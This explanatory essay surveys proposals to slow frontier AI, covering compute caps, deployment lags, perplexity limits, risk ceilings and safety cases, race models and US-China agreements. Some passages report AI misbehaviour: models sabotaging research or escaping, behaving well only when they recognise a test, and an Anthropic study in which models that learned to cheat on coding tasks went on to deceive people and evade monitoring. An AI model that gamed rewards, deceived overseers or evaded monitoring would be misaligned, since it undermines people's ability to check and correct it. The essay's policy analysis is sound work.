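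The reliability of these delay estimates depends on the model behind them. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that dominates top experts is July 2027, and its model assumes that compute grows on a fixed path. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a similar model and varies only how fast AI gets better at judging whether success on a test will carry over to real use. That model reaches the same milestone in June 2027 with the AI Futures Project's rate of improvement, and in February 2029 with a rate one sixth as fast. This 20-month difference is much larger than any delay the Project expects from a 90-day wait.

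The Project would like a longer wait. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that, for AI research, companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow progress and also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or secretly train the next model to share its goals. That second delay is an advantage over a cap, because a company that obeys a cap may still run its newest and least understood model on the chips it has left.

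In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and Dean judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, though they say they might change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period does more in the long run. They would prefer to have both, but think the two are close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is clearly easier to get. They are replying to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who would rather block a company's internal use of new models than move its compute.

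### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Anthropic has voluntarily begun a small version of the waiting period. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. According to the AI Futures Project's model, continuing the practice until AI could do nearly all white-collar work would delay that milestone by about four weeks and fully automated AI research by about two. Lifland also values the practice the company gets in applying such a rule.

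Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. In a passage from his essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. According to Lotz, the company would postpone the run further if necessary.

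In the AI Futures Project's model, the same six weeks delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks finding better training methods, and the run that starts in January will benefit from all of them. Lifland calls such a build-up of unused methods a software overhang. It can cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes, and rivals may steal the methods in the meantime. The Project therefore wants to slow research as well as training runs.

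Amodei and Lifland can both be right. A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival even if its research has hardly slowed, so the delay can be costly for Anthropic without giving the world much more time. Better security and alignment for this one model could also justify a six-week delay, whatever happens to later dates.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. One wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety work, which would slow research more directly. A third thought someone inside would expose a fake pause. Auditing what Anthropic's chips did between November and January would answer the question better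 than waiting for a whistleblower.

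## Limits tied to measured capability or judged risk

Some proposals would restrict AI development based on how capable or dangerous the resulting models are, rather than how much compute goes into the research. Developers could keep working until a model reached a set level of capability or danger, and could continue past it only after showing that it was safe to do so. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about how to measure that level.

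### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of what makes modern AI intelligent comes from one simple process, training a program to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers' other methods mostly make use of what this process produces. On this view, anyone following AI's progress should track how well models predict text, which perplexity measures.

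A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers run the model on text that it did not see in training and note the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*]

The part in square brackets is log-perplexity, or loss, and lower values mean better prediction. If the model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 80, 50, 50 and 31 percent, their geometric mean would be about 50 percent. The perplexity would then be 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time, and the log-perplexity would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

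Pachocki expects models to gain further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and says that developers may not be testing for them today. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, has a log-perplexity of about 0.904. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 percent, and a model at 0.69 would give it 50 percent. The difference compounds with each token, so the model at 0.69 would give a 100-token passage a probability about two billion times higher than GPT-4o would.

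OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the models' log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. Models would cross the window between 0.70 and 0.68 in eleven months at the old rate but in seven weeks at the new one, which would leave little time to agree on how to test them.

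Pachocki wants developers to settle that before anyone uses such models. He also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until researchers had made progress, specified in advance, in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes as it works for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. Pachocki did not say where the first one should be, and several people at OpenAI soon explained that the company was not making a specific proposal.

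*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives a reason to link perplexity to that milestone. It collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Even if perplexity is a poor measure of overall capability, a drop in it may be a reasonable sign that this safeguard is weakening.

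OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea straight away. He called the article the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said that agreeing on common limits would be "very wise and help ensure safety and control" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He added that the labs had already promised in an accord with the White House to set standards for making their systems safer, and that discussing perplexity could help them do so.

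Choosing a perplexity limit would take some guesswork, because developers would have to set it before knowing what a model at that level could do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

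Loss depends only on pretraining, so it doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from a Japanese news site, lists the figures behind this objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
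| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so a limit just below GPT-4's loss would have prevented very little of OpenAI's progress in between. This is a weaker objection to a limit adopted now, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since early 2026.

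A limit on perplexity would roughly halve the pace of progress, judging by the figures in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a linear formula that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

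Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to the leading closed models, especially if a cap made reinforcement learning the only way to make progress. Companies would then put far more effort into reinforcement learning than they did in the period he measured, so a cap might slow them less. Halving the speed of progress would still be a large effect for a limit on a single number.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily get around a loss limit. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, a company could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable as before. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that eventually appears, yet it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

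Overconfidence can have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose one model answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 80 percent confident, which gives it a log-perplexity of 0.50. Another gets 85 percent right but is always 99 percent confident, which gives it a log-perplexity of 0.70. The second model is more accurate but looks weaker by this measure. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model that becomes more confident needs a matching rise in accuracy to score better on perplexity. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are easier to game, though he agrees that a developer could trivially sabotage its own score if it wanted to.

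Even honest companies can get different scores for the same skill. Perplexity is an average over tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.92. If the other splits it into 180, its loss is 0.67, which would put it past Pachocki's window. Dividing by words gives 1.2 for both, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment. But each lab has been measuring loss on its own private code, so a shared limit would require them to use the same test. For now, as oaoage notes, outsiders can compare only how steeply the two curves fall.

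Kaplan also objects that a loss limit could make AI more dangerous, because companies held back in pretraining would do more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning teaches a model whatever earns a reward, which may not be what its developers wanted. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, though no one had trained them to. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues, as Anthropic also did, that labs could spend the time they wait at the limit finding better ways to train models.

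Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would catch both o3 and GPT-4.5. Like every test of a finished model, they can be applied only after someone has built the model, whereas developers can forecast loss before they start a large run. A regulator could reasonably use loss forecasts to decide which training runs to watch and the broader measures to decide which models to hold back.

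### A ceiling on risk

Capability is an imperfect measure of danger, since a very capable model might be safer than a less capable one. In August the AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) suggested that a government could regulate the danger directly, with a rule such as "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would act on their estimates.

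A company that stayed at the ceiling of 1 percent a month for a year would have an 11 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe (1 − 0.99^12). If three companies did the same and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be 30 percent, and with six companies it would be slightly more than half. A ceiling for each company therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the number of companies or a cap on their combined risk. Most companies might stay well below the ceiling, but a company in a race has reason to take as much risk as the law allows.

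The main attraction of a risk ceiling is that it rewards companies for being safer. Lifland and colleagues imagine an AI method that is ten times less efficient than the usual one but safer. Under a compute cap, a company that switched to this method would fall behind and get nothing in return. Under a risk ceiling, the switch could earn the company permission to continue, and competitors would have a reason to adopt the method together. A company with strong evidence of safety could also advance faster than a cap would allow, and could then use more capable AI for safety research and medicine.

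### Judging a safety case

The assessors could judge a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Operators in industries such as nuclear power write them. An AI company that wanted to use a new model in its own research might argue that the model could do irreversible harm only by escaping or by sabotaging that research, that the company's monitors would catch either attempt, and that staff could shut the model down in time. The argument would fail if any of these steps failed. Pachocki wants red teams, people whose job is to find such failures, to attack the safety cases for models near his window.

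Some of the evidence is easy to quantify. Suppose engineers stage 300 escape attempts and the monitor catches every one. A monitor that misses one attempt in a hundred would have only a 5 percent chance of doing this (0.99^300), so an assessor can be fairly confident that the true miss rate is lower. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 staged attempts, all of them caught.

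All of this assumes that real attempts resemble the staged ones. A model that can recognise a test may behave well in it and badly elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Pachocki expects that as perplexity falls, models will recognise tests more often and the main current methods of checking their alignment will work less well. Safety cases would then have the weakest evidence for the models that most need them.

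A limit on estimated risk leaves a lot to judgment. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent risk of extinction per month, and three assessors studying the same model estimate 0.2, 0.8 and 5 percent. The middle estimate is below the limit, but the average is 2 percent, twice the limit. Legislators would have to decide which figure counts and whether a company may choose its own assessors. Nobody can settle a disagreement about extinction by experiment, the way an engineer can test a bridge by loading it until it bends.

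### Blocking models or slowing research

Amodei favours blocking models whose safety has not kept up with their capability. His outline for legislation also includes risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Lifland, responding for the AI Futures Project, said that "Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now".

The words "right now" matter, because in August the Project had called a well-run risk ceiling its best guess at the ideal system. Its reservations were practical. A ceiling takes longer to prepare than a compute rule and is hard to run competently. Risk estimates are also subjective, which leaves more room for an incompetent or malicious government to do damage. An official who wanted to favour one company could accept too low an estimate of its risk, and the error would be hard to prove. It would be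 much harder to pretend that the company used 15 percent of its chips for capability research when it used 60 percent.

Carlsmith divides the problem into safety progress, risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given piece of AI development is) and capability restraint (the ability to stop, slow or steer AI development when safety requires it). A compute cap needs restraint but little risk evaluation, while blocking unsafe models needs both. If risk evaluation is good, blocking is clearly better, because it stops dangerous models and leaves the others alone. A cap delays useful models along with harmful ones, and wouldn't stop a company from using a model that had failed its tests.

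Amodei's approach also suits someone who expects safety to keep up most of the time. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a belief that good operations and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

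Lifland expects the work to take many years. If he is right, a competent assessor would reject every superintelligence submitted in that time, and Amodei's rule would produce the long slowdown that Lifland wants. The case against relying on safety cases now therefore depends on assessors passing models they should reject. Suppose companies submit three models that are too dangerous, and assessors correctly reject such a model 80 percent of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is 49 percent (1 − 0.8^3). A regulator could not count on being able to recall that model, as it can with most products.

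Blocking can also come too late. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to any rule that restricts only the models a company creates, because it would let a software overhang of unused methods build up. If China stole those methods, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. Stein-Perlman adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and prefers compute caps, followed by waiting periods. Amodei's speed limit would deal with part of this, since it applies to research inside the company, but it slows that research by months rather than years.

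### What each rule leaves open

A compute rule more or less fixes how long a model is delayed, whereas a risk ceiling fixes how much risk is allowed and lets the delay vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's next model would carry an 8 percent monthly risk of catastrophe if used today. One regulator imposes a twelve-month delay. Another allows the model only when the risk is down to 1 percent a month, which means halving it three times. The results of both rules depend on how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

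| Time safety research takes to halve the risk | Monthly risk after a twelve-month delay | Wait under a 1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1% | 1 year |
| 12 months | 4% | 3 years |
| 36 months | about 6% | 9 years |
| Never succeeds | 8% | No end |

The two rules give the same result only in the top row. In the other rows, the regulator with the fixed delay allows a dangerous AI model when the delay ends, while the regulator with the ceiling has to defend a wait of unknown length to customers, patients and anyone worried about foreign rivals. A government might well give up before the nine years were over. Gan finds the same problem in a more detailed model, where a regulator can promise both a ceiling and a deadline only if safety research is productive enough.

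Neither rule precisely controls the quantity it targets. The delay from a compute cap depends on how well researchers manage with fewer chips, and a risk ceiling limits only the risk that assessors perceive. If assessors underestimate risk by a factor of five, a company they judge to pose a 1 percent risk per month actually poses a 5 percent risk.

OpenAI's common limits would hold companies at a fixed level of measured capability until researchers reached a milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. That might take six months or ten years, and companies could then proceed regardless of the remaining chance of catastrophe. The advantage is that everyone would know beforehand what they had to achieve, and nobody would have to agree on a probability of extinction.

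A government can also use the rules one after another. Lifland and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest and working towards a risk ceiling as officials become able to run one. Dean and Larsen also see their compute cap as a stopgap, since they think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. Checking a compute cap would do part of the preparation for a risk ceiling, because both require auditors to be able to tell when a company is using AI to automate its own research.

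## Why one developer or country cannot easily slow down alone

A company that caps its own capability research slows down, but its rivals don't have to do the same. If they carry on, they reach the dangerous capabilities first, with whatever safeguards they have. The careful company has lost customers and influence without making the world much safer. A government that slows its own companies has the same worry about rival countries, and some people who think AI is advancing too fast still oppose slowing down for this reason.

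### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the objection as a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses how safely to work, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

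Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both work with complete safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 percent and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team's payoff falls to 0.405, so it has good reason to cut its own safety. Both teams keep cutting until their safety is 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, down from 0.5 when both worked with complete safety.

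A team stops cutting when a better chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger. Suppose *n* teams all work at safety level *s*, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning gives it *s* and losing gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so a win is worth *se* more than a loss, and the cut gains the team ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

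*s* = µ/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. More teams or more enmity makes a disaster more likely. A larger µ makes it less likely, because cutting safety then does little to help a weak team catch up with a strong one. With µ = 2 in the two-team example, neither team would cut its safety at all.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. If each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows everything, the strongest always wins, and its safety level *s* depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. The runner-up could overtake only by working at a safety level below *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), so overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader can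 therefore work at a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without being overtaken, but this limit is close to zero when the lead is very small.

With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
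| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, which is an awkward result for anyone who wants developers to disclose how they use their compute.

### Races in which rivals can respond

The 2013 model leaves out a lot. Each team chooses only once, so teams can't respond to a rival or punish one for breaking a promise. Safety work only slows teams down, and they don't get better at it with time. The model also treats a disaster as no worse than losing for a team with an enmity of 1, which is an odd assumption when the disaster is human extinction.

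*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race. In its model, two states choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make their AI as safe as possible. In a simplified version, a safe win is worth 1, a loss 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. Two equal states each have a 50 percent chance of winning if both race or both pause, but a state that races against one that pauses wins 70 percent of the time. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.7 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so racing is better only if *C* is below about 0.9. If the rival races, racing is better if *C* is below about 2.8.

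Both states therefore race when *C* is below 0.9, and both pause when it is above 2.8. In between, each does best to copy the other. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust, because both states would prefer a joint pause but each fears pausing alone. They also find cases where the leading state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it. Governments act on the cost they perceive, even if it differs from the true cost. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium looks limited now but is growing as people take the danger more seriously.

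*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and observe each other. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, below the firms' full speed of 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The firms care only about profit. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

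If both firms keep to the safety threshold instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard from racing is lower than that, they race. When it is higher than (1 − *g*)α, racing is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between those two values, each firm makes the choice it expects the other to make.

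Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. If the hazard doesn't depend on how far the firms are above the threshold, the two limits are 5 and 10 percent a year. If safety advances at 80 percent of full speed, the limits fall to 2 and 4 percent. Faster safety research makes it easier for rivals to slow down together because they have less to give up. These firms count only their own lost profits, and would slow down at lower levels of risk if they also cared about the rest of humanity.

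Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about information is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues'. In the 2013 model, a team that learns a rival is close behind can respond only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's sprint by racing too, so the prospect of discovery deters the sprint. But a firm that can hide its internal models for long enough can build a lead before anyone responds. In the example with limits of 5 and 10 percent, if firms discount future profits by 15 percent a year and the hazard is 5.5 percent, pacing survives only if progress stays hidden for no more than about a year. At a hazard of 7 percent, pacing survives even if progress stays hidden for almost five years. Real developers can watch one another and respond, so this model's case for disclosure is stronger than the 2013 model's case against it.

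All three models assume that the players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Falling behind pushed people towards the unsafe choice. A planned comparison of higher and lower levels of risk did not support the expected difference. That is a little worrying, since fear of catastrophe is what holds the players back in the later models. Still, a laboratory game is weak evidence about what a company's board would do.

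### Competitive pressure on the companies

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan signed, as did leading scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

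The signatories know the competitive pressure firsthand, but some of them run companies or research departments and could slow their own work. Blaming competition is convenient for anyone who would rather carry on, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down a little by itself. The statement is therefore stronger evidence of what people in the industry believe than of how much a company would lose by slowing down. Those beliefs still matter a great deal, because a company that expects its rivals to race has more reason to race too.

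According to reporting from September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, though Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and the labs will have to earn a profit on that investment. Customers can also switch to cheaper models that anyone may download. Donald Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and his government would have to enforce an American slowdown.

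Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, notes that AI stocks fell after the heads of the leading labs called for a slowdown. Martin thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. But in a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company would race even if it knew the others had slowed down. Companies that only want assurance are closer to what Roussel and colleagues call Trust. A reliable way to check on one another might be enough to get them to slow down, whereas companies in a prisoner's dilemma would need someone to penalise racing.

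### Amodei's race to the top

Competition can also make companies more careful, and Amodei says this is partly why Anthropic was founded. When people join the company because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. He writes that after a few do, those employers almost always become much more interested in the practice. Other companies can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Amodei accepts that there is a race to the bottom, but thinks this race to the top is a powerful way to counteract it.

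The leading company has the most influence of this kind, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Amodei admits this tension and says Anthropic has handled it imperfectly, though he thinks its record justifies the strategy.

His recruiting story comes from someone with an interest in believing it. Better evidence would be a rival adopting an expensive practice soon after Anthropic did, before any law required it, and keeping it when it cost sales. Cheap practices are weaker evidence, because rivals might have adopted them anyway. Embedded evaluators are a possible test. Anthropic committed to them on its own, but the White House then recommended similar steps to the whole industry in its accord with AI companies, so if other companies follow, it will be hard to tell whether they are responding to Anthropic or to the government.

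Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would be a cleaner test because it directly slows the company's research. If OpenAI and Google adopted something like it without a law requiring it, that would suggest that the race to the top can slow frontier development as well as spread good practices. If no company had done so after a year or two, it would seem that companies copy one another's precautions only when those precautions don't slow them down.

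### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The case against an American slowdown starts with the short American lead over China. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months and urges Americans to pull further ahead. If the US slows down for longer than that, Chinese companies could build the most powerful AI first. The Chinese government might then set the rules for using it, and Chinese companies might not be more careful about safety. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which the US protects its advantage in compute and democracies set the rules for AI, and another in which the US fails to act and Chinese companies catch up.

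The objection to slowing down alone assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If the first superintelligence would probably escape control, building it first is worth little, and a country has much less reason to hurry.

An American slowdown would also slow China somewhat. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and may steal their algorithms. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would leave them with less to copy. Suppose the US has a seven-month lead and works at half speed for a year. If China continues at full speed, it gains six months and the lead shrinks to one. If a third of China's progress depends on copying and that third also falls to half speed, China gains four months and the lead shrinks to three.

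Parrack (2026) gives a more ambitious answer in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Parrack argues that the real American advantage is compute, of which the US has about nine times as much as China. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' AI is equally good. On those figures, the American lab could match its counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety and security. The 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, so Parrack and Gan roughly agree on how weakly extra compute speeds up research.

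The US could also run far more AI than China. Suppose the US has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and China spends half of its compute on research. If the US ran one research programme of the same size, it would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much for running AI workers and defending computer systems. If three American labs each ran such a programme, the ratio would be 15 to 1. Wang estimates the American advantage at only 7 to 1, which would still leave a ratio of 13 to 1 with a single programme.

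Parrack adds that slowing down might not set the US back much overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these delays. A slower pace would also give labs time to protect their models from spies, which matters because a lead is worth little if China could steal it overnight.

Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its compute when the US can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* supports this worry, arguing that a country's total compute matters less than how much it can concentrate in one lab. By Parrack's figures, if the Chinese lab in the comparison holds less than 29 percent of China's compute, a project that pooled all of China's compute would have more than the leading American lab. American companies could regain a large lead by pooling theirs,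 but they would have to cooperate with their fiercest rivals.

The second objection is that the US might slow down and then find that its export controls on chips had failed. Those controls do much to preserve the US advantage in compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a US government undecided between enforcing them strictly and giving them up in deals with China. If China's compute tripled while US compute stayed the same, the leading US lab's advantage in research speed would fall from 1.9 times to less than 1.1 times.

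The third is that the US might accidentally lose its lead, perhaps by misjudging China's progress. With research 1.9 times as fast, an American lab that was three months behind could catch up in a little over three months. That calculation holds only if the two sides' AI is about equally useful for research. If recursive self-improvement had already made the Chinese models much better, the gap might widen instead. Parrack's argument is therefore strongest for a moderate slowdown that starts well before AI can do most AI research and is guided by good intelligence about Chinese progress.

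### An American slowdown or an international agreement

A compute advantage may let the US slow down for a while, but not for decades. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, wants a halt that could last decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

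A proposal known as Plan S would have the US and China lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Many recent models already exceed that limit, but people could keep using today's AI. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Anyone whose chips together had more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

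Plan S also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call such a ban controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on compute would fail without it. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without any monitoring. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This may be feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The coalition could impose sanctions on countries that refused to comply, and disrupt their projects if sanctions failed.

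The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows more development. *AI 2040* describes a future the group recommends but does not predict, in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *A short summary of AI 2040*, both countries declare their compute, and everyone stops training new models while negotiators work out the rules. Training then resumes, but frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. They keep the models' weights private, because a secret project could use published weights to start its own intelligence explosion.

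To make cheating less attractive, China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the US would build its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country could try to seize the other's data centres, and the owner would destroy its chips to prevent their capture.

| | American compute cap | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The US government | The US and China, then other countries | The US and China, then other countries |
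| Capability research | Continues with less compute | Pauses, then resumes in the open | Stops above fixed limits |
| Expected delay | About a year | About ten years | Possibly decades |
| Main way it could fail | China catches up | The deal collapses after a large build-up of chips | The deal collapses or a secret project succeeds |

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S but thinks it could plausibly collapse within about a decade, starting another dangerous race. If an agreement had a 7 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have roughly an even chance of lasting the ten years Plan A needs, but only an 11 percent chance of lasting thirty. Plan A would use those ten years to study more capable models and get their help with alignment. Scher and colleagues consider that an irresponsible gamble, because early models may be too weak to solve alignment and stronger ones may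 be too dangerous to trust with it. The choice between the plans depends largely on whether a person fears the agreement breaking down more than the models Plan A would allow.

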